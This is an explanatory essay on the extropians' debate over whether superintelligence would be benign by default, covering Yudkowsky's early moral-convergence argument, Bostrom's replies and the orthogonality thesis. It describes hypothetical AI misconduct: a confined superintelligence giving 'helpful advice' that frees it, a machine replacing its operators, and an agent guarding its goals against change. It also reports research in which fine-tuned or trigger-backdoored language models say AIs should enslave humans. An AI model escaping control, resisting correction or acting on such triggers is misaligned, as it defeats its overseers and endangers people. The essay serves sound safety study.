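# Will superintelligence be benign by default? The extropians and the Friendly AI debate

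## Who were the extropians, and why did they discuss superintelligence?

Extropianism is a branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Max More, a British philosopher working in California, began setting it out in 1988. Extropians valued progress, self-transformation and social order without central control. They hoped to live indefinitely, raise their own intelligence and spread into space. They published a magazine, held conferences and, from 1991, ran an email discussion list.

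One subject on that list was superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Some members expected such an intellect to treat people well because it was intelligent. Some trusted evolution and trade to make it cooperative, and others planned to become superintelligent themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the younger members, at first believed that intelligence would lead to goodness. Around 2000 he changed his mind and began to argue that a superintelligence would be benevolent only if its makers built it to be. He called such a system Friendly AI. Extropians never shared one position on these questions, so each claim is one person's view at a particular time.

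### The magazine, the institute and the list

More studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, where he took up cryonics, the freezing of the newly dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself to keep improving. At the University of Southern California, he and another graduate student, T. O. Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy*, a made-up word for the opposite of entropy. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, dates the first issue to August or September 1988 and puts its print run at 50 copies. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

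The mailing list began in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, considers the list perhaps the most important thing the institute ran, because many people in the mid-1990s first came across transhumanist ideas there. He writes that the quality of the discussions varied a great deal, but that the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals. According to Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the list was the whole movement for most extropians, who had never met another extropian in person.

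lukeprog (2012) explains in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline on the forum Less Wrong, that subscribers had agreed to keep the first years of the list private. He put the cut-off at 1998, but Wei Dai, who made a public copy of the archive, found messages from 1996 and 1997 in it, and lukeprog conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. For the years before 1996, historians have the magazine and people's memories, but not the messages.

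Nick Bostrom, then a young Swedish philosopher, recalls that the list drew extropians and also people who liked futuristic ideas but did not want to join anything. The more thoughtful regulars he names include Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden; Hal Finney, a programmer; and Robin Hanson, later an economist, who wrote about betting markets for ideas and about an economy of minds copied into computers. Bostrom later co-founded a rival, politically broader organisation. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer married to More, wrote manifestos on transhumanist art and later became the institute's president. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, gave the keynote at the institute's first conference, in 1994, on why robots would inevitably supersede humans.

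According to Goertzel, other extropians worked on life extension, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) or robotics, while Yudkowsky thought it best to create a computer smarter than people and let it solve the other problems. That reasoning explains much of the list's interest in superintelligence, since anyone who wanted to abolish ageing and death had a reason to want a better scientist than any human could be.

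### Practical optimism and spontaneous order

More revised the movement's statement of values several times. *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0 (More 1998), lists seven: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. Artificial intelligence appears once in the body of the text, tenth in a list of fifteen technologies that More expected to speed up change. He did not say what goals a machine more intelligent than people would have. Version 2.6, from 1995, had mentioned uploading and had said that "some of us" believed in a coming Singularity (both terms are explained below), but More left both out of the 1998 version.

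The principles therefore bear on AI indirectly. Under the principle of perpetual progress, More described humans as a transitional stage between an animal past and a posthuman future. Under intelligent technology, he expected people to evolve together with "the products of our minds" and eventually integrate them into themselves. In this view, people and machines would not remain separate, so the question of how one will treat the other matters somewhat less. More did favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence he refused to stifle evolutionary advancement.

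In discussing self-direction, More wrote that benevolence goes naturally with self-confidence, and that a benevolent person is more likely to be treated well in return. He was writing about how people deal with each other, though a reader could easily extend the claim to superintelligence and expect a very capable, very secure mind to be kind. His appeal to reciprocity depends on each side being able to help or hurt the other, and he did not consider what happens when one side is vastly stronger.

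More used "practical optimism", which he had earlier called dynamic optimism, to mean a habit of acting on positive expectations, not a prediction that things will go well. He contrasted it with faith, which he described as confidence that an external force such as God, the State or even extraterrestrials will solve our problems. He thought faith makes people passive. Taken literally, the principle implies that we shouldn't wait for a benevolent machine to solve our problems, though More did not draw that conclusion in the text. Hughes, a sociologist and a critic of the movement from the left, accused extropians of the same passivity that More condemned. He argued that the Singularity appealed to them because it required no collective action, and he called it a *deus ex machina*.

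"Spontaneous order" was a separate principle in 1995. It means order that nobody designs, which arises when many agents pursue their own plans using what each of them knows. More's examples included biological evolution, ecosystems, the brain and, above all, the free market, whose prices in his view carry more information than any person or organisation could gather. In 1998 he replaced the principle with the milder "open society", which allows many kinds of institution as long as people are free to leave them. He kept the claim that no group of experts can understand and control a whole economy. Someone who believes this will distrust a single mind, designed in advance and placed in charge, and will look for safety in competition and exchange among many minds.

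### The politics

Extropianism was libertarian from the start. Hughes notes that More and Morrow listed libertarian politics among the magazine's topics in the first issue, and that in 1991 they ran essays on "Privately Produced Law" and "Order Without Orderers". In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British *Observer*, McClellan (1995) introduced extropians as people who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

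Hughes also cites a poll of list participants from February and March 2002. Of the respondents, 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15% held other political views that generally favoured a minimal state. More than 80% were men and more than half were under 30. The poll is weak evidence about the 1990s because it came eleven years after the list began and covered only those who chose to reply. The libertarian share was probably higher earlier, since Hughes reports that non-libertarians became more numerous on the list in the later 1990s.

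On average, respondents to the same poll expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017, and only 21% expected no such event. They could have had medicine or nanotechnology in mind as well as AI, so this was not a forecast of superintelligence, but it does show how near they thought radical change was. Their politics also limited the remedies they were inclined to consider, since people who saw the state as a threat to their own self-transformation were unlikely to ask it to supervise research. Hughes says that list members generally dismissed talk of technological catastrophe as easily fixed or as a risk worth taking, though he was campaigning for a more democratic transhumanism when he wrote this and gives no count of messages.

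### Good, Vinge and the intelligence explosion

The idea of superintelligence and the worry about it both predate the extropians. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom's history quotes this passage but ends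 the quotation just before the condition about control.

Good had seen the danger earlier. In passages that lukeprog collected, he wrote in 1959 that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained why being able to switch a machine off would not be enough. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and in time replace them with robots, so people would have to watch its "motivation" as they watch that of politicians. He proposed an association to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. In 1982 he suggested that, since philosophers had not settled ethics in 2,500 years, perhaps people should build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the answers. That would leave the hardest part to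 the machine, which is in tension with his 1959 proposal that people give the machine its aims, since they would have to settle those aims before switching it on.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea the name that extropians used, the Singularity. It is the point at which minds smarter than human ones take over technical progress, after which prediction becomes very hard. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: a computer that "wakes up", a network that does so, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge argued that animals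 can adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster than we do would, he reasoned, have a similar lead over us.

Vinge was more frightened of superintelligence than his later reputation among enthusiasts might suggest. He wrote that human extinction was one possible result, and perhaps not the scariest. He doubted that anyone could confine a superintelligence, because one that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also set it free. He doubted built-in rules too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted competitors, which competition would favour. What hope he had lay in starting conditions, which people can still influence, and in a maxim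 he remembered from Good: treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors. He admitted that most of his friends did not believe in the maxim, since it is hard to say what the stronger party gains by following it.

### Seed AI, takeoff and uploading

Three more terms recur throughout the debate. A seed AI is a program designed to improve its own design repeatedly until it is superintelligent. Goertzel describes Yudkowsky's version as a fairly simple program of moderate intelligence that can keep making itself smarter by rewriting its own code. The seed AI is an engineering plan based on Good's argument, but it uses one machine instead of a series of machines.

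The takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A hard takeoff happens too fast for people to correct their mistakes, while a soft takeoff is gradual. Good's argument does not settle which to expect. Each machine may well be followed by a better one, but progress could slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Bostrom reported in 2005 that transhumanists still disagreed, with some thinking a sudden change likely and others thinking it would never come. The speed matters because laws, rival machines and ordinary repairs have time to work in a soft takeoff, whereas the outcome of a hard one may depend entirely on the goals the machine starts with.

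Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer so that the person continues there. In Bostrom's description, someone scans a brain in fine detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and photographing the slices under powerful microscopes. Software uses the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a powerful computer runs the result. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive this. Those who thought so saw superintelligence as something they might become, so the question of what it would be like was partly about their own character.

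### Three meanings of "benign"

Whether a superintelligence would be benign depends on what "benign" means, and the debaters often failed to distinguish three meanings. One is *good for the humans alive now*, which means that they survive, keep their freedom and get help they would welcome. Vinge meant this when he named "benign treatment" as the goal for people who chose to remain unaltered.

Another meaning of "benign" is *morally good by some objective standard*, regardless of what humans prefer. A machine could be benign in this sense and still do things that every living person would hate. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) reports a suggestion that relies on this meaning: if greater intelligence makes machines more moral than we are, we have no standing to protest when they disregard our primitive values.

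The remaining meaning is *a worthy successor to humanity*. Moravec, as Goertzel quotes him from a 1993 interview, said that people are "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket" and that what matters in the long run is what is left over. A future without people could satisfy him if something impressive came after them. Goertzel contrasts this detachment with More's hope for posthumans who would "exude benevolence", and sees a contradiction at the core of extropian thought. Part of the conflict disappears once the meanings are separated, because More was describing how a superior being would treat others, while Moravec was describing what would be worth having in the universe. They still disagreed about how much the people now alive count.

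A case from Good's 1970 paper shows a further difference between the meanings. In it, machines take over, humans die out, and the machine society continues in all its complexity, but no machine is conscious. For the humans this is the worst outcome. As a succession it looks pointless, since nobody is left to take an interest. Yet Good, adding up happiness and misery, gave such a world a value of zero. He ranked it above the many human societies in which most people had lived wretchedly, because he thought their value was negative.

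An argument for one kind of benignity cannot be used as an argument for another. A proof that intelligence leads to true morality would not show what will happen to people unless true morality also favoured keeping them. Vinge suspected that moral terms might stop applying once minds can merge, copy themselves and share thoughts directly. He wrote that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

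### Timeline, 1988 to 2006

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | More and Morrow publish the first issue of *Extropy*. |
| 1991 | The extropians mailing list starts. |
| 1992 | More and Morrow found the Extropy Institute. |
| 1993 | Vinge presents his paper on the Singularity. |
| 1994 | The institute holds its first conference, in Sunnyvale, California. |
| 1995 | More issues version 2.6 of the Principles, with "spontaneous order" among them. |
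| 1997 | *Extropy* moves from paper to the web. |
| 1998 | More issues version 3.0. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue on the list over whether a superintelligence would discover the right morality. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association (Hughes gives 1997). |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*. |
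| 2006 | The Extropy Institute's board closes it, considering its mission essentially complete. |

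## Would a superintelligence discover what is right and do it?

In 1982 Good suggested that people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers to ethics. Yudkowsky, then 19, went further in 1998. He expected a superintelligence to work out what is right and do it, and he wanted its makers not to give it their own values. His view is a form of moral convergence, the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds arrive at the same correct morality and act on it, whatever values they began with. If the claim is true, the makers of a superintelligence don't have to design it to be morally good, because making it intelligent enough will have that result.

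### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument runs through Yudkowsky's messages to the extropians list, his essay *Singularity Analysis* (1998) and his *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999). Its steps are these:

1. There may be an objective morality, which holds whatever anyone thinks of it.
2. Nobody yet knows what it is.
3. A mind more intelligent than ours is likelier to find it.
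4. A mind that finds it will be bound by it.
5. Therefore people should not impose their own values on an AI.

In January 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that questions of right and wrong are questions of true and false, of the same kind as a question about the mass of a particle. He called this philosophy Externalism. In a message that August, he said that some goals are facts about the universe, and that any rational system will arrive at them just as it will arrive at the correct speed of light.

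In another message he said that he didn't necessarily believe in objective morality, but that his best course was to act as if it existed. He reasoned in December 1998 that if there is no objective morality, none of his choices can be wrong, so he loses nothing by acting as if there were one.

He turned the wager into a procedure that a machine could follow even if it started with no goals. He set it out in symbols in a message of 24 February 1999. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, which has probability *p*, or every goal is worth nothing. If every goal is worth nothing, so is every option open to the machine, so that possibility adds zero to each option's expected value. Option A then has an expected value of *p* × V(A) and option B has an expected value of *p* × V(B), where V is what an option is worth if something does matter. If A has the higher expected value for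 one value of *p*, it has the higher expected value for every *p* above zero. The machine can therefore act as if something matters without knowing how likely that is.

In a passage of his FAQ that an admirer quotes in a later Less Wrong post, *Real meaning of life has been found*, Yudkowsky asks whether an AI with a blank slate for a goal system can reason its way to any goal, and he answers yes. He called such goals "interim" goals. The AI still has to learn what matters, and Yudkowsky thought superintelligence was the best means of learning it, so creating a superintelligence becomes the first subgoal. He meant the reasoning for people too, since he took the question about the meaning of life to mean why anyone should get up in the morning. He opens the FAQ by saying that humanity's role is to become or create its successors.

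The procedure has two weak points. Dan Fabulich, a subscriber writing from Yale, objected in March 1999 that "some goals have value" and "no goals have value" do not cover all the possibilities, because a goal may have value to one agent and to nobody else. Yudkowsky answered within hours that he had already separated interim goals from objective morality. He added that the machine need only assume that one option is "most correct", and that a reader could add "to the AI" after that phrase. This answer weakened his case, because if each machine finds what is correct for itself, there is no reason to expect them all to find the same morality.

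A commenter on the Less Wrong post raised the other problem by asking why a machine with no goals would carry out the calculation. A rule that makes it compare expected values and choose the larger is already a motive, and the programmers put it there.

Yudkowsky's second step came from his distrust of evolution. Natural selection shaped human desires to spread genes, he argued, so there is no reason to expect them to match what is truly right. He described one subscriber who put survival first as "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". In a passage that Fabulich quoted in December 1998, Yudkowsky said he had good reason to think the human mind could not find moral truth, which he expected to be as unintuitive as quantum physics. A participant in the thread *Singularity of another kind* replied that the logic he trusted had equally arbitrary evolutionary origins. Yudkowsky could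 have answered that selection rewards accurate beliefs about predators and rivals. But that helps only if the ability to form such beliefs also works on moral questions, and he denied that it does in humans.

He argued for the third step mainly by analogy with science. If moral questions are like questions in physics, a better thinker should be better at answering them. By December 1999 he was saying that the AI would be "a better judge than we are" in every field, including philosophy.

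*Singularity Analysis* gave a full argument for the fourth step. In Yudkowsky's argument, an AI that improves itself passes through many changes of design and worldview. At each change, the machine's other beliefs support a justified goal but not an arbitrary one. If an arbitrary goal is lost at any stage, nothing in the system would regenerate it. He concluded that after enough stages only justified goals will remain. He gave an 85% chance that this outcome becomes certain beyond some point, at least for AIs that humans could design, and thought it nearly certain that justified goals would prevail in any case. As evidence from humans, he mentioned a long tradition of somewhat more intelligent people who replaced the goals evolution gave them with their own.

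Yudkowsky turned his conclusion into a rule for programmers, the AI Prime Directive. In September 1998 it read, "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't justify adding all the "coercions" people wanted, his term for goals or rules that programmers force on an AI without giving it a reason it can examine.

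None of this guaranteed that people would survive. Yudkowsky reduced their fate to three questions, which were whether superintelligences will need our atoms, whether they will consider humans valuable and, if so, whether they will upgrade us by force. He wrote that if they need the atoms and don't value us, we are dead. He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and that the arguments changed monthly. He also admitted that he had once said superintelligences would be ethical without noticing that the ultimate good might require rendering humanity down for spare atoms. So he expected a superintelligence to be good by an objective standard, but had no settled view on whether it would be good for anyone now alive.

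He still wanted to move quickly, arguing on 2 December 1998 that destroying the world takes fewer resources as technology advances, so every year of delay adds to the danger. Once a higher intelligence existed, he wrote, "I've handed over the responsibility."

### The exchange with Bostrom, December 1998

Two days later Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, disputed the claim that nobody knows what the objective morality is. He said people may know a good deal about it while being unsure of the details. Probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If people know some simple moral truths, they may also know that those now alive should get the chance to live through the Singularity, and then it is no longer clearly right to bring it about regardless of the consequences. Bostrom felt fairly sure that waiting would be right if postponing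 the Singularity by one year would greatly improve everyone's chances of surviving it. He added five days later that if ethics contains objective truths, the wrongness of such torture is one of them, but that he was not asserting that it contains any.

Yudkowsky replied about three hours after Bostrom's first message. He would not say he knew torture was wrong, only that it was not right, with at least 90% probability, and that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He argued that if securing the survival of people now alive really is moral, superintelligences will see that and be bound by the same reasoning, so people can leave it to them. This answers how a superintelligence should treat people once it exists, but not Bostrom's case of the year's delay, because people have to decide when to build the machine before they can consult it. Yudkowsky's separate argument about delay was that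 humanity might wipe itself out in the meantime. He also conceded that if superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", and that he saw no way to find out without trying it.

Bostrom then distinguished recognising what is right from doing it, which Yudkowsky had treated as one thing. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 6 December, Bostrom granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but said that whether it acts on this depends on how altruistic it is. He noted that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no threshold of intelligence above which wickedness becomes impossible. He therefore wanted programmers to build strong moral drives into superintelligences and to tie those drives to a moral system that places a great value on human survival.

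Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer", because the programmers might get the values wrong, or two of the values might conflict. He asked Bostrom to define "human", then imagined what could follow from too rigid a definition. People would live for trillions of years, screaming without end, while the machine forbade them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He preferred a quick death. The example illustrated a more general worry. He argued that as the AI improves itself, errors in its starting values will either cancel out, in which case it reaches the correct morality anyway, or build up, in which case nobody can tell where it will end.

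He gave Bostrom's plan a 1% chance of bringing people to "paradise" through coercions in a case where the alternative was extermination. Even this required either a ban on enhancing human intelligence or the same coercions on humans. Imposing lasting coercions on humans, he said, would divide the probability by another hundred, to one in ten thousand. He offered no calculation for either figure, so they show little more than how pessimistic he was.

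Bostrom had also written that, whether or not it was moral, people would want to make sure that superintelligences are kind to humans and allow them to upload. Yudkowsky answered that ensuring this would be as immoral as torturing children to death, "but with a much higher certainty of evil". This is hard to reconcile with his second step. If he has no idea what morality requires, and won't claim to know that torture is wrong, he has no basis for being certain that securing kindness is worse.

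In his reply of 7 December, Bostrom proposed that people define a moral system that places great value on their own survival and on their gradual change into posthumans, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The superintelligence would help with the definitions, since it could work out what people had meant by their moral terms and how they intended them to apply. He also suggested a safeguard clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. If people got it wrong, he wrote, "Then possibly we're fucked."

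Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could divert. Bostrom proposed getting into the driver's seat early, while the truck was still moving slowly.

Bostrom then argued that people may protect themselves because they want to survive, even if doing so is slightly immoral. He said Yudkowsky was asking them to engineer their own martyrdom, and he would not vote for that. He thought the universe has enough resources to spare some for the few humans who refuse to upload. He also argued from Yudkowsky's own uncertainty. If human life turns out to have great moral value after a selfish superintelligence has destroyed it, the loss will be enormous, so keeping humans alive is sensible insurance. I think this last reply is the hardest for Yudkowsky to reject, because someone who does not know what is right has reason to avoid irreversible steps.

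Bostrom did not say how programmers would carry out his second step, which was to install the desire to do what people meant. A superintelligence that understands what people meant will do it only if it already wants to, and its makers have to create that desire while the machine is still too simple to interpret them. He promised a paper on controlling a superintelligence, and he returned to the ethics of the subject in a 2003 paper.

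### Why not start with good values anyway?

The two resumed the argument in February 1999. Bostrom said that a being with a fundamental value does not, by definition, want to change it. Yudkowsky offered himself as a counterexample, since he was trying to abolish his own survival instinct on the ground that evolution had put it there. But he was rejecting survival in order to do what is right, so his example did not show someone wanting to change their most fundamental value. Yudkowsky ended by challenging Bostrom to at least agree not to put in safeguards against changing the goals, since leaving them out would make no difference if Bostrom was right.

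Bostrom accepted the challenge. He proposed letting the superintelligence think freely about morality and, once it is intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes, rewrite its own motivations, but he wanted it to start with respect for human rights as a fundamental value. He argued that this starting value would do no harm if an objective morality exists, because the machine would discover that morality and change its values accordingly. If there is no objective morality, or if knowing it does not motivate the machine, the starting values would be people's only protection.

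Yudkowsky said that he would be happy with this "as a rational outcome of the debate". His remaining fear was that a goal the programmers had fixed at startup would conflict with the machine's own reasoned version of that goal, and that the conflict could drive it insane. He preferred to explain to the machine why a goal was worth having. Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, he compared two imaginary designs. The "Bostrom" AI began with the goal of maximising joy and no justification for it, while his own began with the interim procedure. By this stage the two men disagreed less about ethics than about whether unexplained goals make software unstable.

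In March he mentioned that very advanced minds might remain sensitive to their initial conditions, in which case minds that start with different values could end with different values, and convergence would fail. He thought the danger of an early, half-improved mind running amok might matter more. He later abandoned the whole position, and in *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008) called his younger self "massively mistaken" about the nature of morality.

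### Realism and internalism

Yudkowsky's fourth step depends on the phrase "bound by", which can mean either that a mind ought to obey morality or that it cannot help obeying it. A thief is bound by the law against theft only in the first sense. The argument needs two philosophical doctrines to get from the first sense to the second.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes or feels about them. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right necessarily has at least some motive to do it. Yudkowsky's argument needs internalism to be true, although he called his realism "Externalism", the word philosophers use for the denial of internalism.

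| | Internalism is true | Internalism is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Realism is true** | A superintelligence can learn what is right, and judging it right gives it some motive to act. | A superintelligence can know what is right and not care. |
| **Realism is false** | A superintelligence's moral judgements move it, but there is no single truth for different minds to reach. | Nothing connects intelligence with any particular morality. |

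Only the first of the four cases supports the conclusion Yudkowsky wanted, and even that case requires two further assumptions. Intelligence must be the faculty that detects moral facts, and the motive to do right must be strong enough to override competing motives. If a machine had some motive to do right but a much stronger one to make paperclips, it would act on the stronger motive.

The superintelligence also has to make moral judgements of its own. An anthropologist can report accurately that a community considers eating pork wrong, and feel no reluctance to eat it. A superintelligence might likewise know everything that people call wrong without judging anything to be wrong. Bostrom relied on this kind of knowledge in December 1998 when he said that a superintelligence could figure out whatever moral system people use, so he had to add the desire separately.

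David Hume held that reason alone does not supply ends, while Immanuel Kant held that reason itself tells us what we must do. According to a Less Wrong summary of David Chalmers's *The Singularity*, if Kant was right and Hume wrong, people will have less power to set a superintelligent machine's values, but the more rational the machine is, the better its values will be.

### The orthogonality thesis

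In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom turned the position he had taken on the list into a formal thesis. The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, along which a point can move independently. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating decimal places of pi for ever. He allowed a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind could not hold a very complex goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

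Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This definition let him accept much of what his opponents believe. Hume's theory of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom did not rest the thesis on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent may have other desires strong enough to override them. It may also be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Or its design may be so alien that it has nothing resembling our beliefs and desires.

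Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with normal concern for his future, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but noted that the man could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, there could be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, and a superintelligence could lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. It would then not be fully rational, but it would be just as powerful.

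So Bostrom's thesis is compatible with both realism and internalism. Yudkowsky later worded it more strongly than he needed to, listing "moral internalism is false" as part of the thesis when he put it to the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He wrote that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too complex for any agent to hold. He argued instead that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other final goal. His first example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong saw no reason why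 an imagined agent with the impossible resources AIXI needs should fail to design a realistic AI that shares its goal.

Armstrong then listed what anyone who denies the thesis has to believe. They must believe that there is some goal no efficient real-world program could have, and that a human society that badly wanted to build such a program would fail even with a million years and vast resources. They must also believe that no course of reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a system's behaviour, could train an efficient mind to pursue the goal, and that even a well-equipped society that adopted the goal as its own could not achieve it. Armstrong found these claims extraordinarily strong, and it is hard to see how anyone could defend them for a goal as simple as making paperclips.

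He was more cautious about machines that people could actually build, saying that his arguments made the thesis more likely in that case but did not prove it. Some of his evidence comes from human scientists, who have ranged from the humanitarian (Darwin) through the vindictive (Newton) to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. The sample is limited because all these people had much the same kind of brain, but this does little to help the case for convergence, since we would expect minds with a shared biology to agree more than minds without one.

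But an existence claim does not fully answer Yudkowsky's 1998 argument, which was that an unsupported goal gradually drops out as a mind rewrites itself. Armstrong said he would not try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely in this dynamic sense. Bostrom addressed the dynamic question with what he called goal-content integrity. On his account, an agent that wants paperclips can foresee that it will make fewer if it stops wanting them. That change is bad by its present standard, so it has a reason to prevent it, and it repairs the goal when it notices a threat.

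One of the exceptions Bostrom listed comes close to Yudkowsky's case. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as the wish to become compassionate. A machine whose final goal is to do whatever is truly right would revise all its other goals in response to new moral arguments. But somebody has to give it that final goal, so its good conduct would come from its design as well as its intelligence.

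### Objections to the thesis

Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman argued in *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* (2010) that a superintelligence would not automatically be benevolent. Fox also presented the case in a talk, which the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon summarised in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). Fox distinguished two sources of benevolence. An agent may be instrumentally benevolent because others can watch, punish and reward it, but people may be unable to do this to a superintelligence. An agent may also be axiomatically benevolent, valuing the good of others for its own sake, but Fox saw no reason to expect this of a superintelligence either. A machine pursuing a simple goal could use up the things that people value. A machine with a complex goal would try to arrange the world's atoms in a particular way, and people can live in very few of the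 possible arrangements.

Cannon agreed that designers should engineer benevolence with great care, but questioned the reasoning behind that conclusion. Fox had used the human treatment of horses to show how little the strong may do for the weak, and Cannon pointed in reply to the growing animal rights movement. That movement is a fair example of moral progress among creatures who start out with some capacity for sympathy, but the dispute is about whether a machine would start with any. Cannon also doubted that a mind deserves to be called superintelligent if it tries so hard to win at chess or make money that it destroys the setting in which those goals make sense. By that standard, a superintelligence would not wreck the conditions for its own success, but this would protect people only as long as they were among those conditions.

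The most ambitious attempt to derive morality from agency predates the debate. Armstrong cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent is committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of all others. He reasoned that an agent needs freedom and well-being to act at all, so it must claim a right to them. Since it can base that claim only on being an agent, it must, to be consistent, grant the same right to every other agent. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. A paperclip maximiser needs electricity and freedom from interference, but it can secure both without believing that anyone owes them to it. If it claims no rights for itself, it can refuse to grant them to others without contradicting itself.

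In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (not Lincoln Cannon) argued that those who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that a machine will surpass people in everything and escape their control requires general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. But the claim that such a machine could have any goal relies on a narrower, instrumental sense of the word. If so, the two claims cannot both be premises of the same argument.

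This objection has some force against anyone who uses the two senses interchangeably. Bostrom can answer that planning, invention and persuasion would be enough to make a machine dangerous, and he can also grant that the machine could reflect on its goals. A machine that predicts and wins moral arguments has plainly thought about goals, but it still needs a reason to apply the conclusions to itself. The critics would have to show that reflection changes what an agent wants, and in which direction.

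Better knowledge can destroy a goal. In a well-known example, programmers tell a machine to maximise the number of human souls that reach heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Once it fully understands human beings, it finds that there are no souls, so its goal refers to nothing. Goals that sound more sensible, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, might break down in the same way. Yudkowsky was therefore right that greater intelligence can undermine the goals programmers give a machine. But discovering that there are no souls does not determine which goal the machine adopts next. Two machines could repair the same broken goal differently, so this is an argument for unpredictability and gives little support to convergence.

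### Moral knowledge and conduct in language models

Current AI systems allow a partial test of whether moral knowledge is enough to produce good conduct. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, and can usually identify what most people would condemn. If that knowledge were enough, it should be hard to make them behave badly without removing it.

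In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through safety training, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code with insecure code and does not mention the security flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics or the future of humanity. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or giving harmful advice. The original model gave none. In a control version, the user in each example asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Training on the same flawed code in this context did not produce the broad change in behaviour.

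Another version of the experiment bears more directly on moral knowledge. The team trained models to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular marker. These models gave misaligned answers to the general questions roughly half the time when the marker was present, and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. The same network, with the same knowledge of ethics, gave decent or malicious answers depending on the marker.

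The experiment is a counterexample to any claim that moral knowledge guarantees good conduct at every level of intelligence. But training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour led to many others, so in systems of this type values seem to be linked, and some combinations of goals seem more likely than others. That is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible, but it is a reason not to assume that one of a trained model's goals can be changed without affecting the rest.

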